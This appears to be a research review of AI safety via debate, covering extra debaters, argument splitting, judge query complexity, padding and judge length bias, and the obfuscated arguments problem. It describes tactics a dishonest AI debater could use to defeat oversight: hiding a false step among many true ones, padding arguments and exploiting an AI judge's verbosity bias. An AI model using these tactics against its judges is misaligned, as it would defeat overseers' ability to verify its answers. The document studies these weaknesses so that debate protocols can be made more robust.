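If nine out of ten companies agreed on the same wrong answer, they would win a vote. The customer can instead choose two companies that disagree, use the protocol to decide between them, drop the loser, and repeat until the remaining companies agree. The honest company wins each of its contests, so after at most nine contests only companies that agree with it remain. If each contest has a 1% chance of error, the total risk of error is at most 9%. The customer should drop only the losing company, not everyone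 who gave the same answer, because a dishonest company could give the right answer and then deliberately defend it badly.

In this setting, adding dishonest debaters takes up more of the judge's time but barely affects the verdict. Limiting their number would still save time.

Kol and Raz also found that more rounds can make the messages much shorter. For a computation with *d* layers of operations, a protocol with *r* rounds needs communication proportional to *d*<sup>1/*r*</sup>, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the size of the computation. If *d* is a million, *d*<sup>1/*r*</sup> is a million for one round, 1,000 for two and 100 for three.

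Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed that competition between companies can work with real software. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes their prototype, Quin, which checks Windows programs. They tried it on live cloud servers and found it practical and efficient for both the customer and the servers.

### Experiments with more AI agents

Most recent experiments on the number of AI debaters use multi-agent debate rather than judged debate. Multi-agent debate usually ends in a vote. In a typical version, which *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) uses as a comparison, three agents answer independently, revise their answers twice after seeing each other's work, and then vote.

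An extra agent adds a vote as well as an argument. Suppose each agent has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent. Before any discussion, a majority vote among three agents is right about 78% of the time, and among five about 84%. If all the agents make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, however many agents there are.

The measured gains from adding debaters are mostly modest. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), increasing the group from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on mathematics problems with images. The paper attributes this to an "ensemble effect", in which a larger group is more likely to include an agent with the right reasoning. *L-MAD* (2026) also found a modest gain in legal reasoning from adding agents. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), larger groups were more accurate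 on logic problems, but the agents' accuracy before discussion predicted success better than group size did.

Other experiments found that adding agents didn't help or reduced accuracy. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one study where accuracy peaked at four agents, another where it fell sharply between five and ten, and others where it kept rising up to seven or eight. Many of these studies did not consistently report standard errors, so some of the disagreement may be noise. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) tested groups of three to ten agents and found that adding agents generally improved its method's results, but worsened them for one model specialised in mathematics.

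Adding an agent can also mean adding a better model. *RedDebate* (2025) found fewer unsafe responses when the group grew from three agents to five, but acknowledges that the two added agents were more robust models than the original three. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a larger group from that of more robust models.

Discussion can remove the independence that makes a vote useful. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate erased disagreement within panels of AI judges. The paper also cites research by Kohli showing that such panels have far fewer effective votes than members, because the members tend to make the same errors. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that discussion always reduced accuracy on a set of common-sense questions. A majority of strong models in a group did not guarantee an improvement.

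Agents added to a debate can also overturn the view of a larger group. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) reports a 50% change in the outcome after adding 20 agents to a base of 40, and finds that agents who speak later have more influence. If the number of agents and their speaking order affected an AI judge in the same way, a side could sway it by adding allies, even under a limit on turns per side.

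That remains a conjecture, because experiments with a separate judge have mostly tested what an opponent adds. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al., for example, compared one speaker with two opposing speakers, so neither side had an ally. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) comes closer to testing the conjecture. It instructed GPT-4o to read a complete group discussion and choose an answer by the quality of the reasoning rather than the number of votes. Experimenters could give the same instruction to judges of team debates and test whether it works by showing them the same messages under one debater's name and then under several.

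## Does splitting an argument get round a limit on turns or length?

A debater can send more messages without allies by splitting its own argument into parts. If the judge weighs everything that both sides write, the debater can use this to get round a limit on the length of each message until it runs out of turns. Splitting helps much less in a recursive debate, where the debaters pursue only one of the parts.

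### One path through a large argument

If Alice splits each claim into *q* sub-claims, through *d* levels, her argument has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> end points. Bob chooses one sub-claim to dispute at each level, so the debate reaches one end point in *d* steps. With four sub-claims per claim and five levels, there are 1,024 end points and five steps. A sixth level would raise the number of end points to 4,096 but add only one step.

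*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to defend the value. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version. The judge only has to check which version the program uses, without understanding the rest of the change.

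Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that when one end point of an argument is sound, the judge has reason to trust the rest only if the opponent was really looking for flaws.

Alice must state all *q* sub-claims at each level before Bob can choose one, so she states *q* × *d* sub-claims along a path of *d* levels. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, she states 297, although the full argument has 970,299 end points.

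A limit on depth is therefore easy to evade unless the rules also limit width. Alice can fit the same argument into fewer levels by offering more sub-claims at each level. The table shows the options for an argument with 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) end points.

| Levels | Sub-claims at each level | Sub-claims Alice states |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
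| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Alice can therefore still present the whole argument under a limit of four levels, but she has to state about three times as many sub-claims as she would with ten levels. In the last row she writes out everything, and Bob points to one line.

### How much the judge has to read

Even when the debaters write everything out, the judge may need to read very little of it. In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how little.

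Alice and Bob debate a yes-or-no question, *f*, about an input of *n* bits. Alice argues for "no" and Bob for "yes". They take turns writing one bit each, for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The judge can read any bit of the input or the transcript, and can choose each bit based on what it has already read. The debate query complexity of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits the judge must be allowed to read for the honest debater to be able to win every time. The definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript or the debaters' computing power.

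Every message in this model is a single bit, so the debaters have already split their arguments as finely as they can, and a speech of 1,000 bits takes 1,000 turns. A debater can get round a limit on message length by dividing its text into more messages, but this doesn't help it get round a limit on reading.

The main method is the step challenge. It treats a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The debate then goes as follows:

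1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes the position of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the position, looks up the output and the two inputs that Alice gave for that gate, and checks them.

If the true answer is "yes" but Alice's final output is "no", she must have made an error at at least one gate, and Bob can point to it. If she admits the final output is "yes", Bob wins by pointing to that. If the true answer is "no", an honest Alice makes no errors and Bob has nothing to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination, but it does not involve questioning a saved copy of a debater.

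The judge needs log<sub>2</sub>(size) bits to identify one gate, where size is the number of gates, and three more bits to check it, so DQC(*f*) ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(size) + 3.

For a computation with 2<sup>20</sup> steps, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. If Alice splits every step into eight, the computation has 2<sup>23</sup> steps and the judge reads 26 bits. Splitting each of those steps into eight brings the total to 29 bits. To double the original 23 bits to 46, Alice would have to make the computation about 8.4 million times as long.

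Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a method in which the debaters follow a path backwards through the circuit from the final gate. If Alice claims that an AND gate produced 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, and she points to one. If that input comes from an OR gate, which produces 1 when either input is 1, Bob can dispute her claim by pointing to an input that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge checks. This takes at most one bit for each level of the circuit, plus one for the input.

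The better method depends on the shape of the circuit. Suppose a circuit has a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels. The judge reads up to 1,001 bits for a path, compared with about 23 for a step challenge. But the path takes only about 1,000 bits of writing, while Alice has to write a million bits for the step challenge.

### Rounds that the judge never reads

Alice might also try to lengthen the debate with irrelevant rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she gains nothing from rounds that the judge could never read.

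A judge who reads three bits of a debate always reads the first one from the same place. That bit determines which of two places the judge reads next, and the first two bits together determine which of four places it reads last. Across all possible debates, the judge can therefore read from at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 places. A judge who reads ℓ bits can read from fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> places. Deleting a round that contains none of these places doesn't change which side can win, and deleting every such round leaves a debate of at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> rounds.

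The proof has to allow for later messages that refer to the deleted round. The honest debater works out what it would have written in that round, imagines that its opponent wrote 0, and continues from there. It still wins, because its strategy beats anything a dishonest opponent could have written, including 0.

This lemma does not shorten the step challenge, because Bob can send the judge to any gate. The judge will read only a few of Alice's million lines, but it might need any of them. The lemma also assumes that the judge looks only where the rules direct it. A human judge who skimmed the irrelevant rounds and was impressed by them could give a different verdict.

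### What a judge can decide with little reading

Some debates leave the judge with a long calculation at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the step challenge to this calculation as well. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken, and Bob points to a mistake. If the calculation needs a circuit of *m* gates, the judge now reads only log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) + 3 bits.

This leads to their main theorem, that PSPACE/poly consists of exactly the questions with a debate query complexity of O(log *n*), meaning at most a fixed multiple of log *n*. PSPACE/poly is like PSPACE, which debate can settle with polynomially many turns, except that the algorithm also receives a hint of polynomial length, which can depend only on the input's length.

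Every question in PSPACE/poly has a debate whose judge needs a circuit of polynomial size. The logarithm of a polynomial in *n* is at most a fixed multiple of log *n*, so the step challenge keeps the amount the judge reads within the required limit.

In the other direction, suppose a judge can settle a question by reading *a* log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits, for some constant *a*. Across all the possible sequences of bits, there are fewer than *n*<sup>*a*</sup> places it might look, so deleting the rounds it would never read leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table can list where the judge looks after each possible sequence of bits and which verdict it finally gives. The table is short enough to serve as the hint, so the question is in PSPACE/poly.

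Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that checking a million-bit input takes only about 20 queries. This is close to the minimum, because a judge must read at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. The upper bound can be higher, but it is still small. The step challenge would require reading about 43 bits if the judge's original calculation needed *n*<sup>2</sup> gates, and about 63 bits if it needed *n*<sup>3</sup>.

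Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read would save little. Even if it may be wrong a third of the time, it must read at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) − 3 bits when the answer depends on the whole input. Proving that an easy problem needs much more than the minimum would also be hard. A proof that some problem in P needs log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) + 6 bits would imply that any circuit that solves it needs at least 8*n* gates, and the best bound of this kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5*n*.

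### What still grows

Splitting every step into eight adds only three bits to what the judge reads, but it makes Alice's text eight times as long, and Bob has to search all of it. A developer who pays for the debaters' computing time would pay noticeably more. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier protocol can check a full decomposition with a single question to the human judge, but still takes time proportional to *q*<sup>*d*</sup>, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

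According to the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a coder that wrote everything out would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the recursive version, the coder only has to explain the parts that the reviewer disputes.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments, then quote short passages from each other. Barnes replied that this works if the arguments are short enough to write down. She thought it was close to how people would run debates in practice, but using it means giving up hope of checking arguments far too long for anyone to write out. A limit on total writing therefore rules out the step challenge for very long arguments, so debaters must use recursion instead.

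The step challenge also assumes that Bob can find the wrong step, but a debater with limited computing power may not be able to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so little reading would be enough with such debaters, and whether debates between real language models match the theory.

### Rules that keep a debate on one path

In experiments with people, dishonest debaters often avoided following a single line of argument. Barnes and colleagues describe a free-text debate in which the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. In many such debates, both sides kept repeating their most convincing points instead of getting closer to the source of their disagreement.

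Barnes and colleagues responded with a more structured format. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters for the position and claims together. Each debater can then raise any number of objections to the other's argument, within another 250 characters in total. The debater facing an objection either concedes or challenges it. The debaters pursue one challenged objection in the next round, which lowers the remaining depth by one. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

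A false count of the primes up to 20 illustrates the format. The debaters narrow the dispute much as they do in the debate about primes up to 1,023, until the judge just has to notice that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10.

The character limits apply to totals, so splitting an argument does not create extra room. A debater who makes ten objections in 250 characters has an average of 25 for each. Excluding any cross-examination, the two debaters can write at most 1,000 characters between them in one round and 6,000 in six. They can save space by numbering a passage and referring to it later by number. This fits more meaning into 250 characters but adds little to the judge's reading, because the passage is already in the transcript.

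Pursuing a single claim keeps the amount the judge reads within the limit, because the other claims drop out of the debate. It also keeps the number of turns within the limit, because a debater can't use up turns by changing the subject.

However, a debater can exploit the rule by making claims that are all true but misleading. Suppose Alice argues that a medicine works. She claims that 80 of the 100 patients who took it recovered, and that the hospital recorded every case correctly. If both claims are true, Bob gains nothing by disputing either. But Alice's evidence does not support her conclusion if 80 of 100 similar patients recovered without the medicine.

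Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have claimed in that round. Bob can pursue this question instead of one of Alice's claims and explain what is missing. This lets him attack the argument as a whole while still following the rule that only one part goes forward. The same question might help in the simulation example, where every random event is plausible by itself but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob would still have to show the judge how unlikely the result is.

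### Paying to continue

A debater can also prolong the debate through its choice of which claim to pursue. If the rules let a randomly selected debater choose, a dishonest one can return to the same question each time it is selected, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide.

Sending the debate back to the beginning whenever a question is repeated can cause a long delay. Suppose an honest debater needs ten steps to reach a claim that the judge can check, and a fair coin decides who chooses the question at each step. If the other debater repeats a question whenever they win the toss, the honest debater has to win ten tosses in a row, which takes 2,046 tosses on average. A fixed limit on depth would end the debate sooner, but the judge might then face a question as hard as the original one.

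Barnes and Christiano's solution is to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would accept the deduction. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses. If both would, one of them, picked at random, chooses.

Suppose a debater loses 1 point for each choice it makes and gains 50 for winning the debate. A debater who repeats a question 50 times loses as many points as it could gain by winning. The honest debater loses nothing for returning to a question it has already answered, and would lose only 10 points by making ten useful choices. The deductions therefore protect the limits on turns and depth by penalizing debaters who waste them. Each deduction has to be small enough that an honest debater can make a long argument without losing too many points, but large enough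 to discourage repetition.

### Time limits in competitive debating

Competitive debaters can stay within a time limit but speak faster, which gives their opponents and the judge far more to deal with. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026 by a former school debater, describes American policy debate, in which two teams of two give timed speeches. Many speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible, so an eight-minute speech at that speed contains about 2,400 words.

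The author suggests that AI debates could limit tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, and asks whether models would then invent a more compressed, inhuman language. If they did, a token limit could have the same weakness as a time limit. It would restrict the amount of text but not the number of arguments a debater packs into it.

Policy debate also has a rule against saving arguments for the end. The first four speeches, called constructives, set out each side's case, and the last four, called rebuttals, cannot introduce new arguments. The post recommends a similar rule for AI debates, where a critic might hold back its best objection until nobody can answer it. It presents no experiments testing the rule.

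In a comment on the post, Ethan Elasky, another former debater who works on AI debate, was doubtful about borrowing more rules from competitions. He pointed out that human debaters have to present their whole case in their opening speeches, while much of the theory of AI debate concerns arguments too large to present in full. For debates in ordinary text, he suggested allowing a new argument after the first speech only if it answers something new from the other side. In a recursive debate, he thought Barnes and Christiano's payments could solve the problem. If Bob saved a bad argument for what should have been the last round, Alice could give up a little of her score for another round to answer it.

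## Can a debater win by making more points?

Splitting an argument can also sway a judge who decides by counting points. Suppose Alice has two points for Alaska: the glaciers are spectacular, and the traveller doesn't need a passport. Bob has three for Bali: it is warmer, the hotels are cheaper, and the traveller has a friend there. If all five points matter equally, Bob should win three to two.

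Alice then splits her passport point into three by saying that the traveller can go without a passport, has no renewal form to fill in, and runs no risk of the passport arriving late. She now leads four to three, but the judge has learned nothing new, because the second and third points follow from the first.

If each separate point is worth 1 in log-odds, the evidence comes to 2 − 3 = −1, which gives Alaska a probability of about 27%. A judge who counts the restatements as separate evidence gets 4 − 3 = 1, or about 73%.

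Limits on words and turns don't prevent this, because all three versions fit into one message of 100 words. Carro and colleagues also told their debaters to leave out closing summaries, but did not limit the number of points. Even with a cap of three points each, Alice could draw level by stating the passport point twice. The cap would also prevent an honest debater with four separate points from making them all.

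### Rejecting a padded argument

In theory, the aggregation rule can keep padding out of a recursive debate. Li and colleagues define this rule as an algorithm, *M*, that takes a claim *x*, its sub-claims *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*q*</sub>, and an answer *z*<sub>*i*</sub> to each sub-claim. *M* may reject the decomposition, but if it accepts, it must return the correct answer to the claim whenever the answers to the sub-claims are correct. In symbols, *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *L*(*x*) whenever *z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *L*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) for every *i*, where *L* gives the correct answer to any claim.

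Suppose the claim is that Alaska is the better choice, each sub-claim is that one consideration favours Alaska, and the claim holds if a majority of the sub-claims are true. Only two of the five original sub-claims are true, so the claim is correctly rejected. Alice's padded version has seven sub-claims, four of them true, so the claim is accepted. This conclusion is wrong even though all seven sub-claims are answered correctly, so a valid rule must reject the decomposition. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice would then lose immediately.

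Somebody still has to notice the padding. Under the protocol, Bob can either show that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on a few sub-claims or dispute a sub-claim. Disputing one gains him nothing, because Alice has answered them all correctly. More padding also makes her conclusion look less fragile. With three versions of the passport point, four of the seven sub-claims are true, and one error would overturn the majority. With nine versions, ten of the 13 are true, and it would take four errors.

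Li and colleagues leave this to human judgement. They require the aggregation rule to be one that people can easily verify is valid, and they allow it to reject a correct decomposition that is hard to check. A program can easily catch exact repetition by comparing the wording. But "no renewal form" and "no risk of delay" share few words, so recognising them as one point takes some understanding of passports.

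Repeating true sub-claims helps a debater only if the judging rule counts how many sub-claims are true. If the rule requires all of them to be true, stating a true one three times cannot make up for a false one.

Some experiments with ordinary written debates discourage repetition. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) forbids its AI judges from crediting the same argument more than once. It also requires them to address every argument that went unanswered, which could reward a debater for making more points than its opponent has room to answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) warns debaters that they will lose credit for repeating arguments or citing the same evidence in every round. These rules against repetition work only if the judge recognises a restated argument.

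### When the listener can hear only two arguments

A listener can do better than counting arguments, even in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, where the side favored by at least three of five considerations should win but the debate allows only two arguments. In this model, the listener makes the fewest mistakes when the debaters take turns.

Under the best rule for taking turns, the winner depends on which considerations the debaters cite. If the first debater cites consideration 1, the second wins only by replying with 2. The winning replies to the other openings are 3 or 5 against 2, 4 against 3, 2 or 5 against 4, and 1 or 4 against 5. If the second debater has no winning reply, the listener can infer that the considerations it needed support the first debater. The rule picks the wrong winner in three cases. The first debater wins when only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, support it, and loses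 when 1, 3 and 5 do.

People seem to draw similar inferences from what a debater leaves out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could reply with an equally favourable report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that skipping Wednesday would look like an admission that Wednesday's report favoured the opponent.

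In the model, the five considerations are fixed and independent. Glazer and Rubinstein do not analyse what happens if a debater can split one consideration into several arguments, but the effect is easy to calculate if the listener applies each rule without noticing the split.

| What the listener's rule requires | Mistakes with fixed considerations | Mistakes with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| One debater gives any three arguments | 0 | 15 |
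| One debater gives any two arguments | 10 | 15 |
| One debater gives two arguments from the same group | 4 | 15 |
| Both debaters give one argument at once | 5 | 5 |
| The debaters give one argument each in turn | 3 | 3 |

Under the first three rules, a debater with only one consideration on its side can split it into several arguments and win. It wins wrongly in the five cases where it has one consideration and the ten where it has two. Splitting doesn't help under the last two rules, because each debater gives only one argument and the verdict depends on which consideration that argument concerns. The listener therefore needs a list of the considerations before the debate starts and must match every argument to one of them.

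Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate that makes no mistakes when the considerations are fixed. One debater lists three considerations that it says favour its side, and the other wins by showing that one of them does not, much as AI debaters attack a single sub-claim. Splitting one consideration into several makes this debate fail too. If Alice lists three versions of the passport point, Bob has no false one to attack, and Alice wins with only one real consideration on her side.

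### Describing one possibility in parts

Experiments on how people judge probability suggest that they give more weight to something when they see its parts. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis *H* rather than an alternative *A* is *s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)), where *s* measures how strong the evidence for each seems. Listing the parts of *H* tends to raise *s*(*H*). If *s*(*H*) and *s*(*A*) both start at 1, and listing the parts of *H* raises *s*(*H*) to 1.5, the judged probability of *H* rises from 50% to 60%.

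Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw three more diagnoses on the list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

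The longer list may have improved the doctors' judgement by reminding them of diseases they had overlooked, and a debater who breaks a case into parts could help a judge in the same way. But another of the experiments shows a clear error. Redelmeier and colleagues asked each of 52 expert physicians to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack. The outcomes ranged from dying in hospital to living more than ten years, and exactly one had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

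Descriptions can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and headache and said many diagnoses were possible. When they named only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When they named four other conditions as well, 32% did.

Karmarkar (2022) reviews similar effects in judgements about financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts. In one experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky, people thought a trial was more likely to end in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict", although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

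Listing the parts of an event can also lower the probability people assign to it. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) describes earlier research in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". One explanation is that the listed diseases kept people from thinking of more typical ones. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports departures from support theory in both directions.

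The similarity of the parts also matters. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people judged descriptions with varied examples more probable than ones with similar examples. A trip to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" seemed more likely than one to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". If this carries over to arguments, Alice would gain more from restatements that look unrelated, which are also harder for a judge to recognise as padding. It may not carry over, because the experiments asked about possible events and Alice is listing reasons for a conclusion.

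Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A judge could ask for both sides' cases at the same level of detail, or Bob could divide the case for Bali as finely as Alice divided hers. Either would use up some of Bob's word limit.

### Nine arguments or three

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength, because strong messages often contain longer, more detailed arguments. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in which people who seemed to rely on such shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

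*論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number") summarizes in Japanese an experiment in which a message proposed a new graduation examination. Some participants learned that the examination would start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years. In the ten-year group, the number of arguments affected participants' opinions but the quality did not. Quality mattered more in the one-year group, where adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive and adding weak ones made it less so. A debater who adds weak points may therefore become less persuasive to an attentive judge.

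A later paper, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, also compared nine arguments with three, and gave some participants a personal stake by letting them vote on their own final examination questions. Neither the number of arguments nor its combination with personal stake had a significant effect. The arguments were of moderate quality, and the mention of an examination may have made everyone read carefully. These experiments are an imperfect guide to padding because nine different arguments contain more information than three, whereas Alice's restatements add none.

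### What AI judges do with longer answers

No experiment seems to have tested whether splitting an argument into more points helps a debater win. A direct test would show judges two versions of a debate with the same evidence and word count, but with one side's case divided into two points in one version and four in the other.

The closest study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), examines whether a debater can shift the verdict by writing in a style designed to exploit one of the judge's biases. One of these is verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when the extra text does not improve them. This tests the effect of using more words, not of dividing the same words into more points. Kenton and colleagues found that an AI judge favoured longer criticisms until they capped the length, but this also concerns length rather than the number of points.

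Studies outside debate show that many AI judges have this bias to different degrees. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave AI judges 50 pairs of answers in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. On a measure where positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer, three models scored +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter one. All four usually recognised when one answer was less complete, so their preferences did not come from an inability to judge quality. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses padding closer to Alice's, produced by instructing a model to lengthen answers with relevant but redundant sentences. Experimenters could adapt that instruction to produce extra points for a debate.

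Dividing a long argument might also help an AI judge understand it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared AI models' rankings of arguments with those of a formal scoring method. With simple instructions, the models did best on the shortest arguments and generally worse on longer ones. Penalizing debaters whenever they divide an argument could therefore make some judges less accurate.

Length bias matters most when two answers are nearly equal. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested AI models that judge recorded speech, using pairs of responses with equal ratings. Every model significantly preferred the longer response. But the bias barely changed the overall ranking of the systems that produced the responses, because only about 20% of all pairs were ties and no system benefited consistently. A debater who pads every case would benefit consistently, and even a small advantage can change the verdict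 in a close debate.

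## What if the false step is hidden among many sub-arguments?

Splitting an argument can defeat the opponent as well as mislead the judge. When a debate follows a single path through a large argument, the judge relies on the opponent to point to the false part. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The debate can then narrow to one inference that the judge can check. But a debater who knows only that the theorem is false can't identify the lemma where the proof goes wrong.

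This is the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is, because she only has to defend the step Bob picks, and nearly all of her steps are true. She can stay within every limit on turns, length, depth and width, and Bob still can't give a useful reply.

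Under the usual rules, a dishonest debater, Alice, can force a draw by hiding a false step where Bob cannot find it, since Bob's own argument has no flaw for her to expose. A draw is a serious failure in training because a debater that gets the same reward for false and true answers has no reason to prefer true ones.

### The human debates of 2020

Barnes and Christiano reported the problem after testing debate with human debaters and judges. The project grew out of work at OpenAI in late 2019, when Barnes and colleagues looked for ways for non-expert evaluators to get correct answers from experts. Some of the judges they recruited online for the physics debates were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers began accepting only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions on a screening test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The debated puzzles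 were harder, so these judges would need the debaters' help.

Obfuscated arguments still worked after the researchers had changed the rules to deal with evasive answers, shifting meanings and endless repetition. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied. In their examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, the early branches did not show which half of the argument contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to look at every sub-question.

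The researchers then looked for something that would distinguish these arguments from honest ones. The dishonest arguments were long and depended on many steps all being true, but honest arguments could be like that too. When the researchers partly wrote out two honest arguments as trees of sub-questions, each tree had around 30 sub-questions with less than half of the argument expanded. In an argument about a puzzle called "Three bergs", only one branch had reached a question simple enough for the judge to decide.

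The debaters barely disagreed at the end points of these honest arguments. At most, one gave a probability of about 100% and the other gave 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who was 98% sure the honest debater was right could therefore still side with the opponent.

The evidence consists of worked examples, without measurements of how often such arguments win. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. She added that AI models might be able to use the strategy even if people are not naturally good at it. It was also less clear that the strategy helped in free-text debates, where dishonest debaters already had plenty of other tactics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still take the study as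 a sign that training may tend to produce obfuscated arguments in some settings, because these arguments emerged without anyone setting out to study them.

### Two arguments about one number

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number with 2,048 binary digits. It is the product of two large primes, which no known method can find in a feasible time on existing computers. However, quick tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors.

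Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether RSA-2048 is prime. Bob correctly says it isn't. He reports the result of a test, and to show that the test is reliable, he proves a lemma and then proves that the lemma implies the test never mistakes a prime for a composite number. Alice says RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, apart from RSA-2048 itself.

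Bob's test shows that at least one of Alice's two claims is false, but he cannot tell which. If he could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, he could find the smaller factor in about 1,024 halvings, because it has at most 1,024 binary digits. Reliably identifying Alice's false claim would therefore mean factoring the number, which nobody can do.

Alice can give Bob the same reply, that one of the steps in his proof must be wrong but she doesn't know which. If both debaters keep breaking their arguments down, each debate ends with a claim that one debater calls certain and the other calls only very likely. That claim is always true in Bob's argument and almost always true in Alice's, so a judge who checks only one claim will rarely see a difference.

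Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in his proof, that is good evidence for it, whereas nobody would expect to find a factor of RSA-2048 even if one existed. But the researchers found no such obvious difference between the two sides in the physics arguments. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check all of Bob's steps. The researchers also point out that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

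### The odds of finding the flaw

Suppose Alice's argument splits each claim into four sub-claims, through five levels, and exactly one of the 1,024 end points is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that an opponent who doesn't know where the false one is, like Bob, can do no better than guess at random. Bob has a one in four chance of choosing the right branch at each level, so he reaches the false end point in one of every 1,024 debates on average. A judge who could check more end points would need to check 512 for an even chance of finding the false one.

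Bob can give a probability instead of guessing, but the judge then needs a way to score it. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, Alice wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, Bob scores about 0.02 less than Alice when the claim is true and about 5.3 more when it is false. On average, he scores about 0.09 more.

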